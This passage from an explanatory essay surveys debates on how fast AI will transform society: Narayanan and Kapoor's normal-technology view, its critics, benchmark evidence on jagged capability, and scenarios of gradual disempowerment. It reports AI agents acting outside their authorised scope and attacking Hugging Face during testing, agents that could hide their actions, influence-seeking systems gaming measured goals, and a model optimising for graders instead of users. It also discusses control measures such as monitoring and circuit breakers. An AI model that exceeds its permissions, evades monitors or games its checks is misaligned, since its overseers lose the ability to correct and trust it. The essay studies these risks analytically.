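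Narayanan and Kapoor also think that markets can reward caution. Among four companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest safety culture and the best safety record. Uber sold its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its licence and its owner gave up on it, and Tesla faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these differences, though four companies are a small sample. As a counterexample, they cite social media companies, which deployed recommendation algorithms quickly and arguably neglected safety. Regulators were slow to act, partly because social harm is harder to trace to a particular product than a car crash is. Safety is therefore likely to limit the spread of AI least where its harms are hardest to trace.

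Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. Because the set of valuable tasks keeps changing, they do not expect AI to become able to do all of them at once. This assumes that people switch to new tasks faster than machines do, which was true of every earlier machine but might not be true of an AI that learns as well as a person.

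### Why benchmark scores mislead

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam that American lawyers must pass. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam puts too much weight on remembered knowledge, which language models handle well, and too little on skills that are hard to test on a computer. In psychologists' terms, the exam lacks construct validity, meaning it does not measure what people take it to measure.

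"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the easiest tasks to score are generally the least like professional work. A test can show whether a system sorts legal requests correctly, because each has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is hard to score because lawyers can reasonably disagree about how to do it, but automating it would change the profession much more. Forecasts have the same problem. People on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

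"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the better test is to build the product and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. As of early 2025, such trials generally found modest benefits, and the AI mostly assisted people rather than replacing them. Exceptions included copywriters and translators.

In an August 2026 essay, listed among their main essays in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kirgis and colleagues describe the two case studies behind it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish how wide the gap between engineering and research is, but they show that it still existed in mid-2026 on work that no benchmark covers.

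### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that animals, humans and future machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, as people who fear superintelligence often assume. They argue that the important property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people can change the planet's climate, but their brains differ little from those of their distant ancestors. Their extra power comes from knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they argue that it should be compared with people who use AI.

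Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. On the usual account, growing capability gives AI systems power, which then leads to a loss of control. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can stop a capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system's goals would match people's, which is the aim of alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by preventing capable systems from acquiring much power.

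Organisations can control an AI system without having a person approve every decision, which would waste most of the benefit of automation and leave the person approving decisions without checking them. They can audit the system before they use it, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and give it access only to what its task requires. They can also make its actions reversible and install a software circuit breaker, which stops everything when a limit is passed.

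Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI and specifying exactly what it should do. Factory work has already changed in a similar way, from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines and responding to faults. They expect regulation to add pressure but market forces to drive most of the change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Companies will still be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from end to end, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting accidents will limit this.

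"AI as Normal Technology" favours policies that build resilience, preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Examples include better cybersecurity, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper rejects nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. It acknowledges that some of its proposals, such as promoting openly released models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever existed.

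### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project disputed six of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of the objections in the guide but declined to address the rest, because they felt the two sides were talking past each other.

The project responds to the argument about slow diffusion by saying that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its systems and train staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Grok was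 soon back online, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that many adoption figures are weak evidence of how people use AI. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Neither side explains the gap between 12% and 76%. It is too large to be a difference of interpretation, so the surveys probably asked different questions or reached different doctors.

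Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that AI's spread feels faster than that of the personal computer, because each new ability reaches everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use it. But they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. They say less about the project's argument that rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces would be enough for its scenario to happen, because they leave military AI out of their analysis.

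The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took two decades because present-day AI needs far more data than people do, and the group sees no reason why it always should. The group thinks AI could also learn social knowledge quickly, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from.

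This is a good answer to the claim that AI must learn slowly, but a company also has to prove that its cars are safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. That distance doesn't depend on how quickly the software learned to drive, although regulators could accept less direct evidence, such as rates of minor crashes.

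The project finds it no harder to talk about superintelligence than about large machines. A jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person, even if one can quibble over whether a long, thin snake is. The project also denies that human performance is a natural limit. In forecasting, for example, someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with good software did better still.

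Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never tied human ability to biology. They think better data and tools, including tools AI helps create, will keep improving human forecasts. They claim only that forecasting is unlike chess, where enormous computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

The project accepts control as a temporary measure for AI at roughly human level. It compares a much stronger system to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password keeps out ordinary criminals but not an agency willing to spend whatever it takes, and governments that face such adversaries also make sure their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay treats deception by AI as an engineering problem. According to the essay, organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has performed well on lesser ones, and advances in AI also help to detect deception.

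Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with the AI Futures Project about how to act on uncertain risks. In their Knight essay, they call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and they include catastrophic misalignment. They contrast this with nuclear war, which they consider uncertain because nobody can know how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. It argues that by the essay's standard, AI's effect on social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about, is equally speculative. It adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

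The project's argument is stronger here. It can make sense to take precautions against a risk that research might later rule out, especially if they have few downsides. Narayanan and Kapoor's more useful point is that some precautions would leave society worse off if the risk turned out to be zero, as when licensing rules leave the market to a few large companies.

The last objection concerns timing. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what follows their scenario, and the project guesses from their industrial analogy that they mean 50 to 100 years. It says that even then, parents today should prepare for their children's sake. The guide answers that detailed scenarios make sense only within the other worldview, because human choices could still lead to radically different futures. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, who forecast in 2021 what 2026 would look like.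 His technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but he conceded that his predictions about social effects were not.

### What both camps signed

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near term, but found none. Narayanan and Kapoor then wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft. Asterisk published the statement in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

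The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably find other tasks, and industries will hand over work gradually. All five also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal at all.

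The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* writers make almost the same forecasts for 2029. None of them expects strong AGI before then, although the *AI 2027* writers agree "only barely". They expect early 2029 to look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. By then, AI systems may have beaten experts on most existing benchmarks but still sometimes fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight to Paris.

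The forecasts diverge after 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, up from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April. If strong AGI doesn't arrive this decade, they expect AI to remain normal for longer and its remaining flaws to disappear, plausibly within five years of the statement and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think the flaws will last much longer, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. An uneventful 2029 would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides predicted it.

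They also agree on many policies. They want AI developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they oppose giving present-day AI autonomous control of critical systems. They consider alignment unsolved and advise treating every AI system as possibly misaligned. They think rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if a company kept them secret.

### Is there a position in between?

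Readers have often looked for a compromise between the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in the guide that mixing them can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each rests on its own account of how technology affects society. *AI 2027* holds that sufficiently capable AI will overcome the obstacles to its use, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those obstacles lie outside the technology and that better design cannot remove them. For the same reason, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. They add that people looking for a moderate position may find that the normal technology view already is one.

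AI as a normal technology meets the definition of a middle outcome. But other middle positions are more coherent than the guide's warning suggests. The guide says that the arguments about the economy and about safety overlap little, so a person can accept one set and reject the other. Someone might expect slow growth and still fear that AI companies will lose control of their systems. The two views could also be right at different times, with many years of normal diffusion followed by strong AGI. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* side concedes that if the transition is long, AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

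### What would refute the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, and that the disappointment many people felt at GPT-5 in 2025 should not have won anyone over to it. They also describe their core claim, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, as so weak that it seems almost tautological to those who share it. Evidence can count against such a view only if its proponents make dated or measurable predictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made several.

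Asterisk's joint statement gives the clearest test of the normal-technology view: it will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI by about 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though they don't think this would produce superintelligence.

Their essay also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are harder to test than they look. The human forecasters may use "simple automated tools", and if those tools came to include a strong AI system, the comparison would no longer show whether AI outperforms people. The prediction about persuasion also excludes much of what researchers can ethically study. An AI that raised more money for charity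 than professional fundraisers would not refute it, since people often give willingly.

Events in 2026 have tested the safety half of the thesis more severely. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

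The first admission is the most damaging, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer had deployed the agents. Extending trust to AI step by step does not protect an organisation against a system that does harm at the first step. Their view of control has also changed. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard." A year later they call it an unsolved problem that needs urgent investment, though they still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment research.

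Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the incidents support their expectation of continuity. People discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, which gave society time to react. This is reassuring about the agents that were caught, but the evidence would not include any that hid their actions well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and they want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They say that whether the public outcry changes the companies' behaviour is a test of how useful their framework is.

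Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that AI agents are not just tools. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he predicts that some will act without anyone accountable for them. To shut down a harmful agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and have a way to force that hardware off, perhaps in a country that refuses to help. If such agents become common, making companies liable will not be enough to control them.

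The economic half of the thesis needs a separate test. Narayanan and Kapoor propose watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. In 2025 they knew of no case of fast adoption, even where no regulation prevented it. If hospitals and courts began handing decisions to AI within a few years of it becoming able to make them, the predicted limits on the speed of adoption would have failed, even without strong AGI.

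## Uneven ability and long transitions

When Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed the incidents of 2026, they admitted that they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are. That unevenness is central to some forecasts, which expect AI to become superhuman in some fields but stay weak in others, so that the economy still needs people. Other forecasters expect AI to match people at nearly all office work fairly soon, but think it will take years to change most jobs. Both groups describe a middle outcome, and they disagree mainly about whether missing abilities or slow institutions will limit AI's effects.

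### Jagged capability

A system has jagged capability if it exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as developing and marketing a new shoe, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12% more work, were 25% faster, and received higher ratings from graders than colleagues without it. But on a business case in which interview notes changed the meaning of the figures in a spreadsheet, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard, so the consultants had little warning of where GPT-4 would fail.

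Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that this pattern may last a long time. She points out that in 2024 the best models answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small office shop, it chose stock and set prices, but it did not take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sometimes told customers to send payment to an address it had made up.

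Many people expect such weaknesses to disappear. Some imagine a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that does everything a person can do from home, so companies wouldn't have to reorganise to use it. Others expect AI to fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. Toner doesn't rule out either, but she thinks a great deal could happen first, because some abilities will arrive well before others.

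Part of her explanation is that some work is much easier to check than other work. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. If a model solves a mathematics problem in three of a thousand attempts, an automatic checker can find those three within seconds, and the model can learn from them. A business strategy produces one result, years later, and nobody can be sure how much of it was luck. Toner's more everyday example is planning several children's summers around camps, friends and reviews, which doesn't take great intelligence but offers almost nothing to score in training.

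How well a model does a task also depends on how easily it can get the context it needs. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to deal with clumsy web portals, guidance documents that may be out of date, and knowing whom to call for an exception. A model that learned all this for one university might have to learn it again for another.

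Some settings also contain people who want the AI to fail. Customer-service agents and military systems face such adversaries, unlike a scientist's assistant, and attackers can still trick models with instructions hidden in the text they read. Physical work is harder still. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds and rebuilds his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI without decades of such tinkering could advise him well over a video call. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that the consequences of errors matter. He finds tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because writing a report involves no costly action such as buying the wrong item.

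Toner says uneven progress doesn't rule out severe disruption soon, or AI surpassing people at everything in the long run. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive determines who gains power and who gets angry along the way. She expects combinations of people and AI to remain valuable for quite a long time, with people covering for AI's weaknesses. She also thinks anyone who hopes AI will help with safety research or defence against engineered diseases should push those uses now, in case AI turns out to lag in those areas.

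### Mathematics and expense claims

Results from 2026 show how uneven AI ability can be. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best system solved about 5% of the original problems in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

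XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 computer tasks that are closer to ordinary office work and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, extract the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. When the benchmark appeared in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

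That figure is strict because, as Epoch AI explains, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. Opus 4.8 also earned a partial score of 54.8%, the average share of checkpoints it satisfied. Combined with the completion rate, this means it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. The value of such partial work depends on the task. A half-edited video may save someone an afternoon, but an expense claim with the wrong amount is worse than no claim at all.

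The agents dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed new information, and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the software. The same model did better on shorter tasks, scoring 83.5% on an earlier version of the benchmark whose median task takes a person about two minutes.

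*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan and Kapoor cite against automated research, found a similar divide. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each of two research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar data. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

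The agents' success at engineering was a surprise, as nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how they would fail had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents were weaker at judgement. Both began with ideas much like the human researchers' but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

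AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the co-authors, have also publicly argued for a thesis that the result supports. But a second run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in nearly all the same ways, and the two rejections were not close decisions.

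### Do the gaps close or only move?

Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* rose quickly after June. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists full-completion rates of 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, the latter from a run by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks and grading, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, well under the time a person needs. According to the leaderboard, which lists no full-completion rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used only a subset of the tasks.

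Even physical skill, which Toner lists among the abilities likely to lag, can improve abruptly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later, scored 64.9%, beating most systems built specifically to control robots. However, a simulator can score every attempt, and it leaves out much of what makes a real workshop difficult.

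Judgement has improved less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described them as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can verify. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a finding that Mythos 5.2 was still "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when teams of experts used it on difficult biology problems. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Similar problems arose in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

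In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes a related weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an automated grader would reward, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. If he is right, training on checkable work may teach a model to produce what the checker rewards rather than what the user meant.

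*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick, who helped to run the 2023 experiment, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that, or "Jagged AGI". He says the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and have become harder to describe. They will also be harder for a manager to notice.

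Reliability is easier to measure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, in a test on real spreadsheets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model could get that result while being right as often as 91% of the time on a single attempt, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. An analyst would find such a model useful but would still have to check its work.

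On this evidence, particular gaps close within months, but the same kind of gap reappears in work that is longer and harder to check. Agents that had nearly mastered two-minute tasks failed most of the 1.6-hour ones, and Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that agents again performed well below people on a new test across six computing platforms. This is partly a selection effect, because researchers write new benchmarks to be hard for current systems. How people interpret the pattern also depends on temperament. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and so form different expectations of its progress.

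The pattern could end if AI learned to judge work that is now hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the training signal that research lacks, and progress might then be quick. Their AI reviewers, except for one lenient tool, consistently rejected the two bad papers. But the test included no good paper for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or rejected almost everything.

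### Many services in place of one agent

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model of advanced AI in which uneven ability is normal. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within a set budget and deadline. Developers use some of these services to build others. As AI takes over more of that work, the collection grows faster, until it can produce a new service for almost any task people want done.

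Together, such services could do everything people expect from a superintelligence, though none would have long-term plans of its own. The improvement that Good imagined inside one machine would happen across an industry, with people choosing what to build. Drexler's model is a middle view about control. Progress could be fast, and people could still use the services for terrible purposes.

The main objection is that customers may prefer a single agent. With separate services, someone has to break a large job into pieces, pass information between the services and notice when the goal has changed. *OSWorld 2.0* shows how much depends on keeping track of the whole task. A company that could give the entire job to one capable agent would avoid this coordination work, so competition might favour the kind of system Drexler hoped to make unnecessary.

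Developments have partly matched what he described. AI companies sell general models that can both write contracts and control robots, rather than specialised systems. But the companies often run a model as many temporary copies with separate assignments. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 such copies for eight days to write a working operating system. Dividing the work doesn't guarantee control, though, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had limited assignments.

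### When human-level AI arrives before most work changes

Scott Alexander thinks that the limitations of AI will mostly fall away, and that the middle period will come from slow adoption. In his June 2026 list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AGI, in his sense of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time between AGI and the day when AI actually does half of those jobs the diffusion gap. His other intervals also start from AGI:

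| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs (diffusion gap) | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI clearly surpasses the top human geniuses in 90% of fields (superhuman gap) | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
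| People could no longer stop a hostile AI | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander bases the ten-year median for diffusion on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being common in them. He halves that number because AI has spread faster so far. The gap could be much shorter if AI handles its own adoption. A firm that buys computers needs technicians and training, whereas AGI could connect itself to the firm's systems and teach the staff. Nearly all his probability of a gap longer than ten years comes from regulation. He leaves out a 75% figure because by then other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

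His median superhuman gap is shorter than his median diffusion gap, so he expects superhuman AI to arrive first in most cases. If the two gaps are independent, superhuman AI must come first in 44% of cases, for example when its gap is under ten years and the diffusion gap is over ten. Diffusion must finish first in 19%. The order is undetermined in the remaining 37%, and splitting those cases evenly gives a rough estimate of just over 60% for superhuman AI coming first. The true figure on his assumptions is probably higher, since some of the shortest diffusion gaps result from AI becoming superintelligent at organising its own adoption.

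In most of Alexander's futures, the middle period ends when far more capable AI appears, before human-level AI has settled into ordinary use. An insurance company might be four years into handing its claims department to human-level AI when this happens. Its plans, and any economist's forecast based on the earlier technology, would then be out of date.

This conclusion depends heavily on the short superhuman gap. Alexander supports it with chess and Go, where machines went from beating professionals to beating everyone within a few years. But games are among the easiest activities to score, because the rules determine who won. Progress beyond the best experts might take much longer in fields where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good. Alexander himself says that an AI could win some contests through overwhelming strength at one skill while remaining an idiot at another, and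 that real genius needs a large bundle of skills. If the median superhuman gap were ten years instead of four, the race would be about even.

His estimates also assume that governments don't pause AI research. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and thinks a good one could give the world another 20 to 50 years. If the pause came after AGI but before superhuman AI, the world would have time to finish absorbing the AI it already had. On his view, a treaty may therefore be the most likely route to a long middle period.

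A long transition would itself harm some people. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that AI creates an underclass lasting more than a generation, because he expects either abundance or catastrophe to follow soon after mass unemployment. His estimate is less reassuring if the transition lasts fifty years.

### Broad automation without a sudden break

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, described a more gradual route in the Epoch opinion essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They dispute the common story that AI will first automate research, and discoveries will then transform everything else. Research is a small part of the economy, and past growth also came from accumulating equipment and improving ordinary work. Research also takes far more than reasoning at a screen, since scientists run laboratories, manage people and repair apparatus.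 By the time AI could do all of that, it would already be able to do a large share of other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through the economy before it fully automates research.

Erdil adds in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that the missing abilities will take time. Skills that people find effortless, such as moving through a cluttered room or pursuing a goal for months, may need much more computing power than mathematics does. He also doubts that AI could advance suddenly through better software alone, because researchers need computers to run experiments. On this view, the economy changes gradually, with AI taking over more tasks each year as chips, data and robots accumulate.

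Erdil and Barnett expect the change to be gradual but large, with AI eventually automating most work and raising growth enormously, although bottleneck tasks would slow the rise. They left Epoch in 2025 to found Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in this future. The essays don't represent the views of Epoch as a whole.

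Alexander calls Epoch's researchers the smartest people he knows of with late timelines, but he can't work out why they don't expect recursive self-improvement soon. He first thought they were relying mostly on diffusion being hard, but someone from Epoch told him this was wrong. Erdil's essays suggest an explanation. He expects many of the abilities themselves to arrive late, whereas Alexander expects them within about a decade and attributes the delay to adoption.

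The evidence from 2026 partly contradicts the order that Erdil and Barnett expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. AI research may be unusual because so much of it is code that a computer can test, and a factor of 1.9 is far from full automation. But a large speedup inside the AI companies, while most other firms see no productivity gain, would fit the takeover story better than Erdil and Barnett's.

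### Gradual loss of control

A slow transition gives people time to notice problems, but they may not be able to correct them. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how such a transition could go wrong. Like Toner, he starts from the fact that machine learning works best where people can measure success. A police force can more easily train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce actual crime. A company can measure what its customers click on, but whether their lives improve is harder to measure.

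Christiano argues that as AI becomes more powerful, progress on easily measured goals will increasingly outpace progress on the goals people care about. In his scenario, recorded crime falls because victims stop reporting it, and companies report profits that don't correspond to anything useful. Regulators introduce better measures, but more capable systems find ways around those too. Society becomes too complicated for people to understand without help from AI that also favors what is easily measured, and there may be no particular day on which anyone could say people had lost control.

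His essay also describes a more abrupt ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. They would cooperate while that served them, and people would come to depend on them. A war or natural disaster might then cause many automated systems to fail at once, leaving people unable to recover. A sudden catastrophe could therefore follow decades in which AI appeared to spread normally.

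*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI seeks power. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to care what people want, even while the laws that protect people remain in place.

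Each step could look sensible. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets its revenue from a few automated industries has less need to please its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. People may spend more time with AI companions and take more of their opinions from them. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that these changes reinforce one another. Voters might ask the government to restrain the companies, but the companies would supply most of its revenue, and AI systems would help shape what voters believed.

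Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that people could keep power as owners and voters after they lost it as workers. Many groups would have a stake in AI, including rival developers, chipmakers, landowners and ordinary savers whose pension funds hold shares. They might prefer to keep the existing laws and trade with one another rather than risk a fight over who controls AI. If democracy survived mass unemployment, politicians would still need to offer voters a share of the proceeds.

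The objection is strongest in countries that have AI companies to tax and citizens with savings. Someone without savings in a country that imports its AI gains little from an American index fund. The objection also assumes that courts and elections will keep protecting people who have nothing else to bargain with, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Workers who can still halt an essential service have more bargaining power, so people might keep more influence if AI's abilities stayed uneven than if it could do everything.

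## How general-purpose technologies spread

How long a slow transition lasts depends on how quickly people put AI to use, which forecasters mostly estimate from history. Scott Alexander based his ten-year median for the diffusion gap on the personal computer, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite the forty years that electric power took to transform factories. The two comparisons give different dates partly because the first measures how fast a technology spreads and the second measures how long companies take to change the way they work, which can happen long after every desk has a computer.

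### What makes a technology general-purpose

The usual three-part definition of a general-purpose technology (wide use, steady improvement and further inventions) comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). They called the third property "innovational complementarity", meaning that the technology makes invention more productive in the sectors that use it. The electric motor had this property because, besides providing cheaper energy, it let engineers design better factories, which in turn enlarged the market for motors.

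The makers and users of a general-purpose technology face a coordination problem. A chipmaker has more reason to improve its chips if carmakers are designing cars around them, and carmakers have more reason to design those cars if they expect better chips. Each side's investment also benefits the other, which doesn't pay for it, so both tend to invest too little and too late. A general-purpose technology can therefore spread slowly even when everyone would gain from a faster start.

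AI keeps improving, and people in most kinds of office work can use it. It will take longer to learn whether AI leads to more innovation in farming or construction.

### Adoption curves

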